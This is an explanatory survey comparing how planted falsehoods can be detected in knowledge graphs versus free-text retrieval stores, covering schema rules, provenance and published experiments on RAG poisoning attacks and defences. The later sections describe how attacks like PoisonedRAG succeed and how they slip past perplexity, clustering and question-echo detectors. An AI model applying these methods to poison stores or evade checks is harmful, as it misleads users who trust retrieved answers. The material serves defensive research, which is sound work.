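# Are planted falsehoods easier to detect in a knowledge graph than in free text?

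## The question and the terms it needs

A language model can answer a question from what it learned in training or from what it looks up in an external store. The store may hold ordinary text, such as web pages and company documents, or a knowledge graph, which is a collection of short statements about named people, places and things. People can plant false statements in either kind of store, hoping that a model will repeat them. Some researchers expect these statements to be easier to find in a graph than in text, while others expect the graph's structure to help hide them.

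The Russian airline Aeroflot has its headquarters in Moscow. A dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models, lists this fact along with wrong cities to put in Moscow's place, including Stockholm. Suppose somebody plants the Stockholm version in a text store as "The carrier runs its fleet from a head office in central Stockholm." A checker, human or software, gets a grammatical sentence and perhaps a web address and a date. The checker has to work out which carrier the sentence means and that it is about a headquarters, then find something to compare it with. Other passages may mention Moscow, but nothing connects them to this one until somebody reads both. However, the sentence's style, odd emphasis or surrounding text may offer clues.

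In a graph the same claim is (Aeroflot, headquarters location, Stockholm). Wikidata, the public graph that volunteers edit, has an identifier for the airline (Q58707) and one for the relation (P159), so a checker doesn't have to interpret the claim. It can look up every other value under those two identifiers and find Moscow at once. It can also look for a reference and check that the value is a city, though Stockholm passes that check. A second value isn't necessarily an error, either. In the MaRDI portal, a research-data graph for mathematics, the relation *headquarters location (P423)* covers the city where a headquarters "is or has been situated", so a company that has moved its headquarters to another city has two true values.

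### Triples, schemas and provenance

A triple is a statement in the form subject, relation, object. *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that Cardiff is located in Wales and Wales is contained in the United Kingdom. A program can chain these two triples to conclude that Cardiff is in the United Kingdom, though neither triple contains that fact. It can use a false triple in such a chain just as easily as a true one.

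A knowledge graph is a collection of triples over named entities. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) call the definition contentious and adopt an inclusive one, a graph of data intended to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world, with entities as its nodes and relations as its edges. They also stress identity, meaning which nodes stand for the same real thing. The Aeroflot lookup depends on identity because, if the graph held the airline under two unconnected nodes, Moscow could be recorded on one and Stockholm on the other, and looking up either node would return only one of the two values.

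The schema is the set of rules about which types of entity (classes such as city or person) and which relations exist, and how they may combine. Wikidata calls relations properties, and its schema consists of property constraints. Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) work through several in *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations*. The value of "place of birth" has to be a location. Lionel Messi's birthplace, Rosario, satisfies this rule because Wikidata lists it as a big city, and "big city" falls under "geographic location" in the class hierarchy. Another constraint bars Guam and three other US territories as a country of citizenship and directs editors to use the United States instead. A subject violates a single-value constraint if it has two different values for one relation, unless the statements carry an extra note, such as a date, that distinguishes them. An earlier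 paper by Ferranti, De Souza and colleagues, *Formalizing and Validating Wikidata's Property Constraints using SHACL and SPARQL*, estimates that 99% of Wikidata's properties have at least one constraint.

A false triple that breaks none of a graph's rules is a schema-conforming falsehood, such as one placing Aeroflot in Stockholm where the rules require only a city. *A Survey on State-of-the-art Techniques for Knowledge Graphs Construction and Challenges ahead* (Hur, Janjua and Ahmed, 2021) divides the correction of graphs into fact validation, which compares a statement with the world, and inconsistency repair, which compares it with the schema's restrictions. Comparing a triple with the world can be hard. For *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (2026), researchers searched Wikipedia for sentences expressing the triples of FB15k, a standard test set, but found none for many of them.

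Provenance is the record of where a claim came from, who entered it and when. Graphs record it at different levels of detail, as the case study of ten graphs in *Knowledge Graph Re-engineering Along the Ontological Continuum* (2026) illustrates. Google Data Commons attaches the address of the original provider to every triple. Bio2RDF, a life-science graph, keeps provenance only per dataset, so a checker learns much less about one odd statement. Text can also have provenance, such as a web address, an author or an edit history.

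Text retrieval, the conventional form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), does not use a knowledge graph. Software cuts documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts each question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and gives them to the language model along with the question. A passage that contains a planted claim is called a poisoned passage.

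### Curated graphs and graphs built from text

Research on poisoned knowledge graphs covers two quite different situations that are easy to confuse because of the terminology. Zhao and colleagues note that many people use the name GraphRAG for any method that retrieves from a knowledge graph, though it is also the name of a particular system that builds its own graph from documents.

A curated graph such as Wikidata exists before anyone asks a question, and an attacker can edit it directly, so a planted claim is a triple from the start. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the whole graph and insert a small number of triples per question, but cannot delete or change existing triples, since many real graphs require extra permissions for that. The attacker also adds no new entities or relations, because these would be more likely to draw attention.

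In the other situation, the attacker can only add text to the document collection and cannot edit the graph directly. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of attack on GraphRAG, which builds its graph from documents. GraphRAG splits the documents into chunks, and a language model extracts entities and relations from each chunk and describes them in words. An algorithm then groups related entities into communities, and the system stores a summary of each community. To answer a question, the system fetches the relevant entities, relations and summaries together with some of the original chunks. The attacker therefore still writes prose, and whether the planted claim becomes a triple, and which triple, depends on the extraction step.

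That step can be untidy. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about a handshake deal that let the University of Oregon use Donald Duck's likeness for its mascot. A false document claims that, contrary to popular belief, the deal featured Mickey Mouse. The triple extracted from it has "Mickey Mouse's Legacy in Animation Education" as its subject, "popular misconception" as its relation and a whole clause about Donald Duck as its object. A rule about types can check very little in a triple like this.

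Graphs built from text also tend to have weaker schemas. Hur, Janjua and Ahmed cite a finding that only 19% of the triples in NELL-995, a test set from a system that harvested facts from the web, conform to that system's schema. Some newer systems derive the schema from the data. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) describes one that also links each entity and relation to its source text. If some of the source documents are planted, the schema comes partly from the attacker's text. *GraphMERT* (2025) scores extracted triples once for support in the source text and once for validity under the graph's rules. The support check relies on the source being trustworthy, so a triple extracted faithfully from a poisoned passage would get the top score for support.

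### The argument for structure and the argument against it

The argument that falsehoods are easier to detect in a knowledge graph starts with how explicit a triple is. It names its subject, relation and object, so a program can compare it with every other statement about the same subject and check its types and whether it has a source. Contradictory claims that could go unnoticed for years in two documents appear side by side as two values. When a system gives a wrong answer, a person can check each triple in the chain behind it. Free text allows these checks only after someone has read it.

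The argument against structure is that these checks mostly test form, and a careful liar gets the form right. A planted triple that reuses existing entities and relations looks like millions of legitimate ones. It also lacks the cues that might have made a reader suspicious of the claim in text, such as a strange tone, a vague attribution or a dubious website. Passing a check can also lend the claim credibility, because a reader or a language model may trust a correctly typed claim in a database more than the same claim in a stray paragraph.

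### What "easier to detect" can mean

The store may reject a planted claim at entry, so that no system ever retrieves it. If the claim gets in, somebody may flag it, whether a second or a year later, or it may fail to change the answer.

Schema rules don't necessarily block data that breaks them. Wikidata saves a value that breaks a constraint and shows the editor a warning, according to *Inform users about constraint violation*, a ticket from around 2020 on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' issue tracker. Even "mandatory" constraints are only "more or less strong hints to the editors". So a badly typed triple on Wikidata counts as flagged, and somebody still has to remove it.

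A system resists a planted claim when the claim fails to change its answer. This is different from detecting that the claim is false. Suppose a system retrieves the Stockholm claim but still answers "Moscow" because the model learned the right city in training. The falsehood remains undetected in the store, and another model that reads it may answer wrongly. A system can also detect a falsehood without resisting it, if a checker flags the claim but nobody acts on the flag and the system keeps using it.

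There is far more published evidence about filtering at question time, and about resistance, than about keeping planted claims out. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 135 studies by where in the process they act. Of 64 papers about attacks, 42 start by planting something in the store. Of 56 papers about defences, only four work on the store itself, and two of those trace a bad answer back to the passage responsible. Another 12 act during retrieval and 21 after it, and the rest deal with access and privacy.

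### The measures

Attack success rate is the share of targeted questions that a system gets wrong after an attacker plants falsehoods. Liang and colleagues define two versions. The untargeted version counts any answer that differs from the true one, and the targeted version counts only the answer that the attacker wanted. The untargeted figure includes questions that the system would have got wrong anyway. To separate these errors from those caused by the attack, Zhao and colleagues choose particular wrong answers in advance and look for those. A rate of 20% means that the system resisted the attack on 80% of the targeted questions, but it doesn't show whether anyone noticed the planted claims. Xu and colleagues warn that rates from different papers are hard to compare because the attackers have different knowledge and budgets. For example, one well-known rate of 97% comes from an attacker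 who knew each question and planted five passages for it.

Some detectors score text by perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to a language model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each successive piece of the text, so 1 means no surprise at all. For example, in the Aeroflot dataset a model completes the sentence about the headquarters with "Moscow, Russia" in three pieces, with probabilities of about 0.99, 0.54 and 1.00, which gives a perplexity of 1.23. High values can be a sign of garbled or unnatural text, such as a string of words that a program has tuned to get retrieved. Fluent text from a language model tends to have low perplexity, so a filter that flags high values is likely to miss it.

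A detector usually gives each item a score, and somebody picks a threshold above which items count as suspect. ROC AUC summarises the scores without fixing that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jiang and colleagues had one language model rate the credibility of whole documents and of the triples extracted from them. The ROC AUC was 0.86 for documents and 0.67 for triples. Part of this gap may come from how the triples were labelled. Each triple seems to have carried the label of its document, and a false document can contain true statements. Rating such a statement as credible would be correct but would lower the ROC AUC. How much of the gap comes from this is unclear.

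Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, and recall is the share of bad items that the detector flags. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows that ROC plots can mislead when good items far outnumber bad ones. Knowledge graphs and text collections probably have this imbalance, since most of their content is presumably not planted.

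Suppose that a store holds 10,000 claims and one of them is planted. A detector catches 95% of planted claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On average it flags 0.95 planted claims and 0.05 × 9,999, or about 500, true ones. Precision is then

0.95 / (0.95 + 499.95) ≈ 0.0019,

so about 0.2% of the flags are right, roughly one in 530. In a store of a million claims with 100 planted, the detector finds 95 of them inside a pile of some 50,000 flags. A person who spent one minute on each flag would need about five months of full-time work.

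The same detector has a ROC AUC of 0.95, and its precision would also be 95% in a laboratory test where half the items are planted. But for half of its flags to be correct in the store of 10,000, it could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 true claims.

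## What a schema can and cannot rule out in theory

A schema rule either passes or fails each statement it checks. If the rule matches the world exactly, it never flags a true statement, so it avoids the many false alarms that can hide a planted claim in a large store. A false triple that breaks such a rule is probably the easiest falsehood to find in any store. How much this helps depends on how many false triples break a rule and whether the planted ones are among them.

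### How the rules work

The first argument for structure is that a knowledge graph has a fixed list of relations, so software can reject any triple whose relation isn't on it. Free text has no such list, so a writer can falsely claim that Aeroflot is based in Stockholm by mentioning its head office, its home base or the building where its board meets.

Next come the types. TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026), in *TRIAGE*, a framework for measuring the quality of graphs built from text, write the basic check as a product of three terms:

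valid(s, r, o) = [r is in the schema] × [the type of s fits r] × [the type of o fits r]

Each term is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't, so one failure makes the product 0. A triple that puts Aeroflot's headquarters in Stockholm scores 1, since Aeroflot is a company and Stockholm is a city, but one that puts it in the Volga scores 0, since the Volga is a river. In this framework, a graph's schema compliance rate is the average score of all its triples.

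A type rule doesn't always reject a value of the wrong type. Hogan and colleagues distinguish a validating schema, which lists violations, from a semantic schema, which lets software infer new triples. Suppose the value of "headquarters location" must be a place, and somebody enters Leo Tolstoy. A validator reports that Tolstoy isn't a place. Software that treats the same rule as semantic infers that he is a place and adds that to the graph. This software can detect an error only if the schema also has a disjointness rule, here that nothing is both a person and a place. Because the graph already lists Tolstoy as a person, the inferred type then creates a contradiction.

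*Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how people build and maintain knowledge graphs, uses birthdates as its example of a single-value rule, since a person can have only one. In its account, a statement that breaks a constraint cannot enter the graph, which is much stricter than Wikidata's warnings.

In OWL, the web's standard language for semantic schemas, two names can refer to the same thing. If a company can have only one headquarters and the graph lists both Moscow and Stockholm, OWL software infers that they are the same city. The graph then implies that Moscow is the capital of Sweden. The software reports a contradiction only if the graph also states that the two cities are different. According to *Semantic Web* (2024), a survey of these standards, rules written as "shapes", for which SHACL is the main language, treat different names as different things. A checker who wants to catch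 false values therefore needs shapes or something like them.

With shapes that limit how many values a relation can have, software can find every clash by sorting the triples by subject and relation, then scanning the list once for subjects with too many values. In a text store, 10,000 passages make about 50 million pairs to compare. Software can narrow these down by topic, but a person or a model still has to read each remaining pair and judge whether the two passages disagree.

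### Counting the false values that pass

The strength of a rule depends on how many wrong values it excludes. Suppose a graph has one million entities, including 50,000 cities, and the true headquarters of Aeroflot is Moscow. A type check that accepts only cities rejects 950,000 of the 999,999 wrong values, or about 95%, and passes the other 49,999.

Suppose a second rule requires the city to be in the company's country of registration, and that country has 500 cities in the graph. Only 499 wrong values pass both rules, so the schema excludes 99.95% of the possible wrong values for the headquarters. It now rules out Stockholm but still allows Saint Petersburg.

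If errors were random, about one in 20 would get past the first rule and one in 2,000 would get past both. But real mistakes aren't random, because people and programs tend to confuse things that resemble each other. Hogan and colleagues point out that "Santiago" could refer to a city in Chile, a city in Cuba, Santiago de Compostela or an indie rock band. A type check would catch a mix-up between a city and the band, but not one between two of the cities.

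An attacker doesn't choose at random and needs only one false value that passes, so it makes little difference whether there are 49,999 of these or 499. The second rule matters more for which values it excludes than for how many. To make Aeroflot look Swedish, an attacker would also have to plant a false country of registration, which would clash with the stored value, Russia. When rules connect several relations, an attacker has to plant more false triples to support a bigger lie, and each one can be caught. If each had a 30% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a lie that needed three would have a 66% chance of triggering at least one flag.

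Stricter rules also exclude more true statements. Many companies are registered in one country and have their head office in another, and the country rule would flag all of them. If 3% of the companies in a graph of 100,000 were in this position, this rule alone would produce 3,000 false alarms. The graph's maintainers would then have to drop the rule, list the exceptions or get used to ignoring its alarms.

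Surveys of the field describe the same limit. Hur and colleagues discuss a 2020 method that repeatedly adds predicted triples to a graph and checks the result against SHACL shapes and the other rules of the schema. They object that it finds triples that violate the schema but ignores false ones that fit it, and that it can only be as good as the constraints written beforehand. Nasir, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *OntoKG-EQ*, concede the same about their own system for financial data, where SHACL conformance "concerns structure only". Their data for three stock markets conformed to the shapes, but their audits of the sources found scaling errors. A type rule requires only that a figure be a number, so it accepts one that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

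To find a false triple that fits the schema, a checker needs evidence about the world. In *Knowledge Graph Validation*, Huaman, Kärle and Fensel (2020) sort the available methods into those that look for corroborating paths elsewhere in the same graph and those that consult outside sources such as Wikipedia or a search engine. They also distinguish false triples that give a thing the wrong type, give a relation the wrong value, or state that two entries refer to the same thing when they don't. They found no validation methods for this last kind, the false equality statement. This gap matters because one such statement between two people or two cities merges everything the graph holds about them, and it may not break any type rule.

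### What a clash shows

When a planted value does clash with a stored one, the rule shows that something is wrong but not which value is wrong. *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases*, by Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki, illustrates this with a salary table that lists two amounts for V. Smith, 5,000 and 8,000, and a rule that each name has one amount. The paper defines a repair as a version of the data that satisfies the rules and differs from the original by a minimal set of changes. Deleting the first amount gives one repair, and deleting the second gives another. Both are minimal, so the definition gives no basis for preferring either.

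They then define a consistent answer as one that holds in every repair. The salaries of P. Jones and M. Stone, who have one entry each, are consistent answers, but neither of Smith's amounts is. Some weaker statements about Smith's salary do hold in every repair, such as that it is 5,000 or 8,000, and that it is more than 4,000.

For Aeroflot, the attack would change the consistent answer from "Moscow" to "Moscow or Stockholm". Arenas and colleagues note that new information can remove consistent answers in this way. The attacker partly succeeds, because the system no longer gives the true claim, though it doesn't repeat the false one. The untargeted attack success rate would count this as a successful attack.

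The number of minimal repairs also doubles with each separate clash between two values, so 20 clashes give 2^20, or just over a million. The logical consistency score in the framework of TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues avoids choosing among them by counting every triple that takes part in a violation, so the true value, Moscow, lowers the score as much as the false one, Stockholm.

Choosing between conflicting values takes information from outside the rules. Hur and colleagues describe methods that rely on each source's reputation or on a majority vote among sources. A more elaborate method gives each triple a credibility weight and keeps the consistent set with the highest total weight. Finding that set is NP-hard and becomes impractical as the number of statements grows. If the weights come from counting sources, an attacker can influence them by planting the same claim in several sources.

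Still, a clash is a very good flag. If the rule is sound, at least one of the two values is false, so a person who checks both will always find an error. By comparison, the hypothetical detector with a ROC AUC of 0.95 was right about one flag in 530. Not every error found this way is planted, and a rule that ignores dates will also flag a company that has moved its headquarters. Even so, a person can work through a list of clashes, and free text has no direct equivalent.

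### When the true value is missing

A value can clash only with another value. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) gives the example of a small graph in which no triple connects Leonard Nimoy with *Star Wars*. Under the closed-world assumption, a missing triple is false, so Nimoy did not act in the film. Under the open-world assumption, a missing triple is unknown, so he may have. Large graphs mostly need the open-world assumption because they are very incomplete.

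Under that assumption, a missing value is not treated as an error, and a false value that fills the gap contradicts nothing. If the graph has no headquarters for a company, a planted one becomes the only value on record. These gaps are common. Hur and colleagues cite findings that Freebase, an earlier public graph, had no birthplace for over 70% of the people in it, and that almost half of the entities in DBpedia, a graph derived from Wikipedia, had fewer than five relationships. A rule allowing only one birthplace per person could therefore catch a false one for at most 30% of the people in Freebase, because the rest have no recorded birthplace for it to conflict with.

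The graph probably also has more gaps for obscure entities. It is likely to include the headquarters of a national airline but may not include that of a small supplier, and a language model is less likely to have learned about the supplier in training. If so, the rule protects least against falsehoods about entities that are also poorly covered in the model's training.

Validation languages treat the data as complete, but this helps find missing data rather than false data. *A Review of SHACL* (2021) gives an example in which every employee must have an office number, and the validation report lists Anne because she has none. If somebody enters a false office number for her, the violation disappears from the report even though the graph now contains a falsehood.

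Hogan and colleagues describe stricter, closed shapes, which forbid any relation they don't mention. If the shape for cities doesn't mention founders, a triple giving Pedro de Valdivia as the founder of Santiago violates the shape if it is closed but not if it is open. Closing a shape would stop a planted triple with an unmentioned relation, but it doesn't help detect a false value for a relation the shape does mention.

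A graph's owner can also declare only part of the graph complete, which is called the local closed-world assumption. An airline that keeps a full list of its own flights can treat any flight outside the list as nonexistent, so any added flight contradicts what the graph implied before. This would expose a planted flight, but a genuine new one would produce the same contradiction. The protection comes from controlling who may change the list, and a company could control changes to a folder of text documents in the same way.

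Software can also combine the two approaches by first inferring what follows from the semantic schema and then validating the result. Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus (2025), in *SHACL Validation in the Presence of Ontologies*, give the example of a rule that a pet owner must have a pet. If the graph records Linda's pet bird under a separate relation for birds, the check doesn't count it until software infers that a pet bird is a pet. Similarly, a rule that allows only one value misses a second value if the two are recorded under a general relation and a narrower one. Oudshoorn and colleagues prove that even very simple semantic schemas make the combined check EXPTIME-complete, which means that in the worst case the time needed can grow exponentially with the combined size of the rules and the data. If the rules are fixed, the time grows only polynomially with the data, so a large graph with a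 modest schema is more manageable than the first result suggests.

### The credibility argument as a calculation

Critics of structure argue that a planted claim gains credibility by passing the checks. To make this precise with invented numbers, suppose that a graph receives 1,000 triples, of which 900 are true, 90 are accidental errors and 10 are planted. The checks pass 98% of the true triples, 10% of the accidental errors and all of the planted ones, since the attacker made them fit the schema. The graph then accepts 882 true triples, 9 accidental errors and 10 planted claims, or 901 in total. In the last column of the table, half of the planted claims break a rule and fail, and everything else stays the same.

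| | Before the checks | All planted claims pass | Half of them pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 1,000 | 901 | 896 |
| Accidental errors | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| Planted claims | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Errors of both kinds, as a share of all triples | 10% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Planted claims, as a share of the errors | 10% | 53% | 36% |
| Planted claims, as a share of all triples | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.56% |

In the middle column, the checks cut the error rate to about a fifth of what it was, but they don't remove any planted claims. The planted share of the graph rises slightly because the checks remove some of the other claims. More than half of the remaining errors are now planted.

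The 99 rejected triples don't help in finding the attack, because they consist of 81 accidental errors and 18 true statements. Someone who studied them would conclude that the graph's problem is carelessness. If half of the planted claims fail instead, the 104 rejected triples include 5 planted ones, or nearly 5%, compared with 1% of the incoming triples. The rejected triples are then a good place to look for an attack, and a planted claim found there may lead to others from the same editor.

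Validation lowers the planted share of a graph only if planted claims pass less often than everything else. In this example, 891 of the other 990 triples pass, or 90%, so validation lowers the planted share if fewer than 90% of planted claims pass. These figures assume that only 10% of accidental errors pass, which may be optimistic because many mix-ups involve things of the same type. If half of the accidental errors passed, the error rate would fall only to 5.9%, and planted claims would make up 18% of the remaining errors instead of 53%.

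Before the checks, a triple picked at random had a 90% probability of being true. Among triples that pass, the probability is 882/901, or 97.9%, so it is reasonable on average to trust an accepted triple more than an unchecked one. But a reader who does so also puts more trust in the ten planted claims, even though the odds that a triple is planted rather than true barely change, from 1:90 to 1:88. Passing the checks is strong evidence that a triple is not an accidental error, but almost no evidence that it is not a planted falsehood. Whether people and language models actually trust structured claims more is an empirical question that this calculation can't settle.

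Averages may also understate the harm. A user who looks up facts at random encounters a planted claim about once in 90 lookups, but attackers presumably plant claims where they expect people to look.

TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues propose an optional "trustworthiness index" for a graph, a weighted sum of six scores, one of which is the schema compliance rate. They suggest giving that score more weight in fields that depend heavily on the schema. If ten false triples that all conform are added to a graph of 1,000 triples, 900 of which conform, the compliance rate rises from 0.900 to 0.901, so the planted claims slightly raise this part of the index. The other five scores include the extraction model's confidence and whether several documents contain the same triple. Theage of agreement between documents comes closest to testing truth, though only if the documents are independent. The index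 was designed to detect extraction failures, and the process includes review by a human expert, so this is not a fair criticism of the design, but it is a reason not to use the index as a defence against planting.

### What the theory assumes about the attacker

The pessimistic column of the table assumes an attacker who knows the schema and can choose the value. An attacker can easily learn Wikidata's schema because its constraints are public. The rules of a company's private graph may not be public, and an outsider who has to guess them will sometimes be wrong.

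A graph's owner is in the strongest position to plant falsehoods in it. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) studies owners who deliberately add false triples to their own graph so that a stolen copy will give bad answers. The paper requires these triples to be structurally plausible, meaning that they fit the existing pattern of connections, and semantically coherent, meaning that they make sense as statements. It reports that a single method of generating them often fails to meet both requirements. If this is hard for an owner with full access, it should be harder for an outsider. A detector that has learned the graph's regularities may still flag a false triple that fits the schema but makes little sense, though experiments are needed to show how well such detectors work.

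The assumption that the attacker can choose any value is more doubtful. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer can use any of the 499 cities, but one who wants a particular answer has a single value, which the rules may forbid. This probably helps the defender less than it seems to, since a plausible lie usually has the right type already. For example, someone who wants to discredit a politician will name a real company as the source of a bribe, which is the type of value the rules expect.

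The stored data also limits an attacker's choice of falsehoods. If a relation allows only one value and the graph already has the true one, an attacker who can't delete triples, like the one in Zhao and colleagues' study, can't add a false value without contradicting it. But many relations allow several values, such as a person's children, employers or awards, and adding a false one creates no contradiction.

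Neither assumption holds well for a graph built from text. The attacker writes a passage, and a language model selects the entities and relations to extract from it. The extraction may turn a careful lie into a malformed triple, like the one with "popular misconception" as its relation, which a type check might then catch by luck. It may also turn a clumsy lie into a well-formed triple and discard the wording that would have looked suspicious. Strict checking is also often impractical for these graphs. In NELL-995, rejecting every triple that breaks a rule would remove four fifths of the data, most of which was presumably not planted.

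## Experiments on detecting poisoned passages in text retrieval

A text store has no schema, so a detector has to look for signs of planting in the wording of a passage, in the set of passages that a question retrieves, or in the model's answer. Most experiments use passages from the same attack, introduced in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). For each targeted question, a language model writes five short passages that support the same wrong answer. Each passage begins with the question itself, which helps the search find it.

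In one of the original tests, the attack succeeded on 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with a store of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini answering. It succeeded 62% of the time when GPT-4o-mini also wrote the planted passages and 84% when the stronger GPT-4.1 wrote them.

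Detection rates here are recall, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean passages that a detector flags. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) has the most useful comparison, because it tests ten defences on the same retrieved passages and reports both rates for each. The table shows its results for Natural Questions, with a store of about 24,000 documents, five planted passages per question and ten retrieved. Each test was run twice, first with PoisonedRAG's passages as its code inserts them and then with the opening question deleted from each passage.

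| What the detector looks for | Detected | False alarms | Detected, question deleted | False alarms, question deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High perplexity | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Perplexity gap between the halves of a passage, or unusual similarity to the question | 81% | 6.5% | 24% | 6.1% |
| Near-duplicates | 32% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Tight clusters | 100% | 15% | 93% | 15% |
| The question repeated word for word | 100% | 2.5% | 12% | 2.3% |
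| Contradictions between passages | 6.5% | 46% | 13% | 39% |

The experiment is small, with 40 test questions per collection. Kumar and Sahaym wrote most of the detectors themselves from published descriptions, and they report that one detector was faulty in an earlier draft and blocked most of the clean documents.

These false-alarm rates apply to retrieved passages, not to the whole store. Still, if the rate were the same for questions that nobody had attacked, a filter that wrongly removes 15% of clean passages would delete one or two of the ten passages retrieved for such a question.

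### Perplexity and style

A perplexity filter removes passages whose perplexity is above a threshold. The system's owner usually uses clean text to set the threshold, for example so that only 1% of clean passages exceed it.

This worked against some early attacks. A 2023 attack by Zhong and colleagues tuned random text until it closely matched the target questions, which tends to produce unnatural wording. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that several defences detected between 67% and 94% of that attack's passages, but between 8.7% (a perplexity filter) and 34.2% of the passages from its own attack, which keeps the text fluent.

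PoisonedRAG's passages are also fluent, since a language model wrote them, and the perplexity filter in the table caught none. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, a perplexity filter lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 62% to 60%. They attribute this to the variety of text in a real store, where no single threshold suits every source.

In one of Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a perplexity filter caught 94% of planted medical passages with no false alarms. But they had generated those passages themselves from the attack's template, whereas the Natural Questions passages came from the attack's creators. The filter was probably detecting the style of Kumar and Sahaym's generator.

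A trained classifier can use more of a passage's style than perplexity does. *RAGuard* (2026) trained one on pairs of genuine and planted passages. In its test on Natural Questions, half of the passages were planted. The classifier detected about 23% of them, and 85% of its flags were correct, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 4%. The ROC AUC was 0.69. Many of the planted passages were close rewrites of genuine ones, so their wording gave the classifier few clues. If only one passage in 100 were planted, about one flag in 18 would be correct.

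A language model can also act as the detector. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a method designed to find passages with hidden instructions, such as one telling the model what to answer. It detected 95% of those passages on Natural Questions and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. Against passages that only assert a false claim, it did worse than flagging at random, detecting 10% of them and wrongly flagging 20% of clean ones.

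### Near-duplicates and tight clusters

An attacker who writes five passages for one question will probably repeat the same claim in similar words. The simplest defense based on this repetition is to delete exact copies. *PoisonedRAG* tested it by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for each passage and removing passages with identical hashes. The attack success rate didn't change on any of the three datasets. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one passage, it stayed at 99%. GPT-4 had worded each passage differently, so there were few exact copies to remove.

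Later filters compare meaning instead, using lists of numbers like those in the search. Passages about the same false claim end up close together because, according to *SeCon-RAG* (2025), passages made for the same question often share phrasing or a template. *TrustRAG* (2025) uses the standard K-means algorithm to divide the retrieved passages into two groups and treats an unusually dense group as suspicious.

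Kumar and Sahaym also ran TrustRAG's released code, unmodified, on PoisonedRAG's released passages, giving it five planted passages and five clean ones for each of 100 questions. TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the planted passages and 12.2% of the clean ones. It still removed 98% of the planted passages after they deleted the opening question from them. RAGDefender, another clustering filter, removed 88% of the planted passages and 5% of the clean ones, and 83% and 7% without the question. Of the detectors they compared that don't need training, these two depended least on the exact wording of the attack.

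When the search returned only five passages, all five were planted for 86 of the 100 questions, and TrustRAG left the model with no passages for 84 questions. This prevents the attack, but the user gets no retrieved evidence. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, TrustRAG cut the attack success rate on HotpotQA from 81% to 6%, but accuracy was 60%, compared with 92% for the same system with no attack and no defence. In their logs, the filter often deleted every retrieved passage even when all of them were genuine, presumably because genuine passages on one topic also resemble each other.

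Clusters can also disappear. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, TrustRAG's filter caught all the planted medical passages when they were much shorter than the clean ones. When Kumar and Sahaym lengthened the planted passages to match, the filter missed about 80% of them, whether the added text was real prose or shuffled words.

### Passages that echo the question

A simple check for poisoning is a one-line program that flags any passage repeating the user's question word for word. In the table, this program did as well as any detector on PoisonedRAG's original passages, catching all of them with 2.5% false alarms. It caught 12% when the passages no longer contained the question.

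Attackers lose little by deleting the question in this setting, because 93% of the planted passages still came up in the search without it. Kumar and Sahaym acknowledge that the share would probably be lower in a store of millions of passages. Honest passages, such as FAQ pages, can also repeat a question. The one-line program wrongly flagged 30% of clean passages in their financial documents.

Some more sophisticated detectors depend on the same clue. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) presents a filter that is also called RAGuard, though it is unrelated to the classifier above. It compares the perplexity of different parts of a passage and checks how similar the passage is to the question. The paper reported satisfactory detection in tests with five planted passages per question, and stable error rates as the number of planted passages rose. In Kumar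 and Sahaym's version, the ROC AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.76 and the detection rate from 81% to 24% when they deleted the question from the passages and changed nothing else.

They then looked at 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used planted passages that contained the question, and another five used passages with a different giveaway, such as a repeated fragment or an unusual length. Twelve of the 21 didn't report a false-alarm rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice. High detection rates in this literature may therefore reflect how the test passages were made more than how well the detector would find a falsehood.

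Length is one such clue. On the medical documents, word count alone separated planted from clean passages perfectly. Kumar and Sahaym's own trained detector had learned this clue, and when they lengthened the planted passages with shuffled words, it missed 98.6% of them at its normal threshold. Its ROC AUC was still 0.95 because it ranked most planted passages above most clean ones, but nearly all their scores had dropped below the threshold. With a new threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, it would have missed 32%, but the detector's owner would need to know that the planted text had changed to choose that threshold.

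### One planted passage or five

A single planted passage may be enough for an attack to succeed. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted five PoisonedRAG passages for each of 100 Natural Questions queries, and the model's answer contained the attacker's target for 92 of them. When they gave the model the planted passages one at a time, at least one passage produced the target without the other four for 91 of those 92 questions. The same was true of all 96 successful attacks on HotpotQA.

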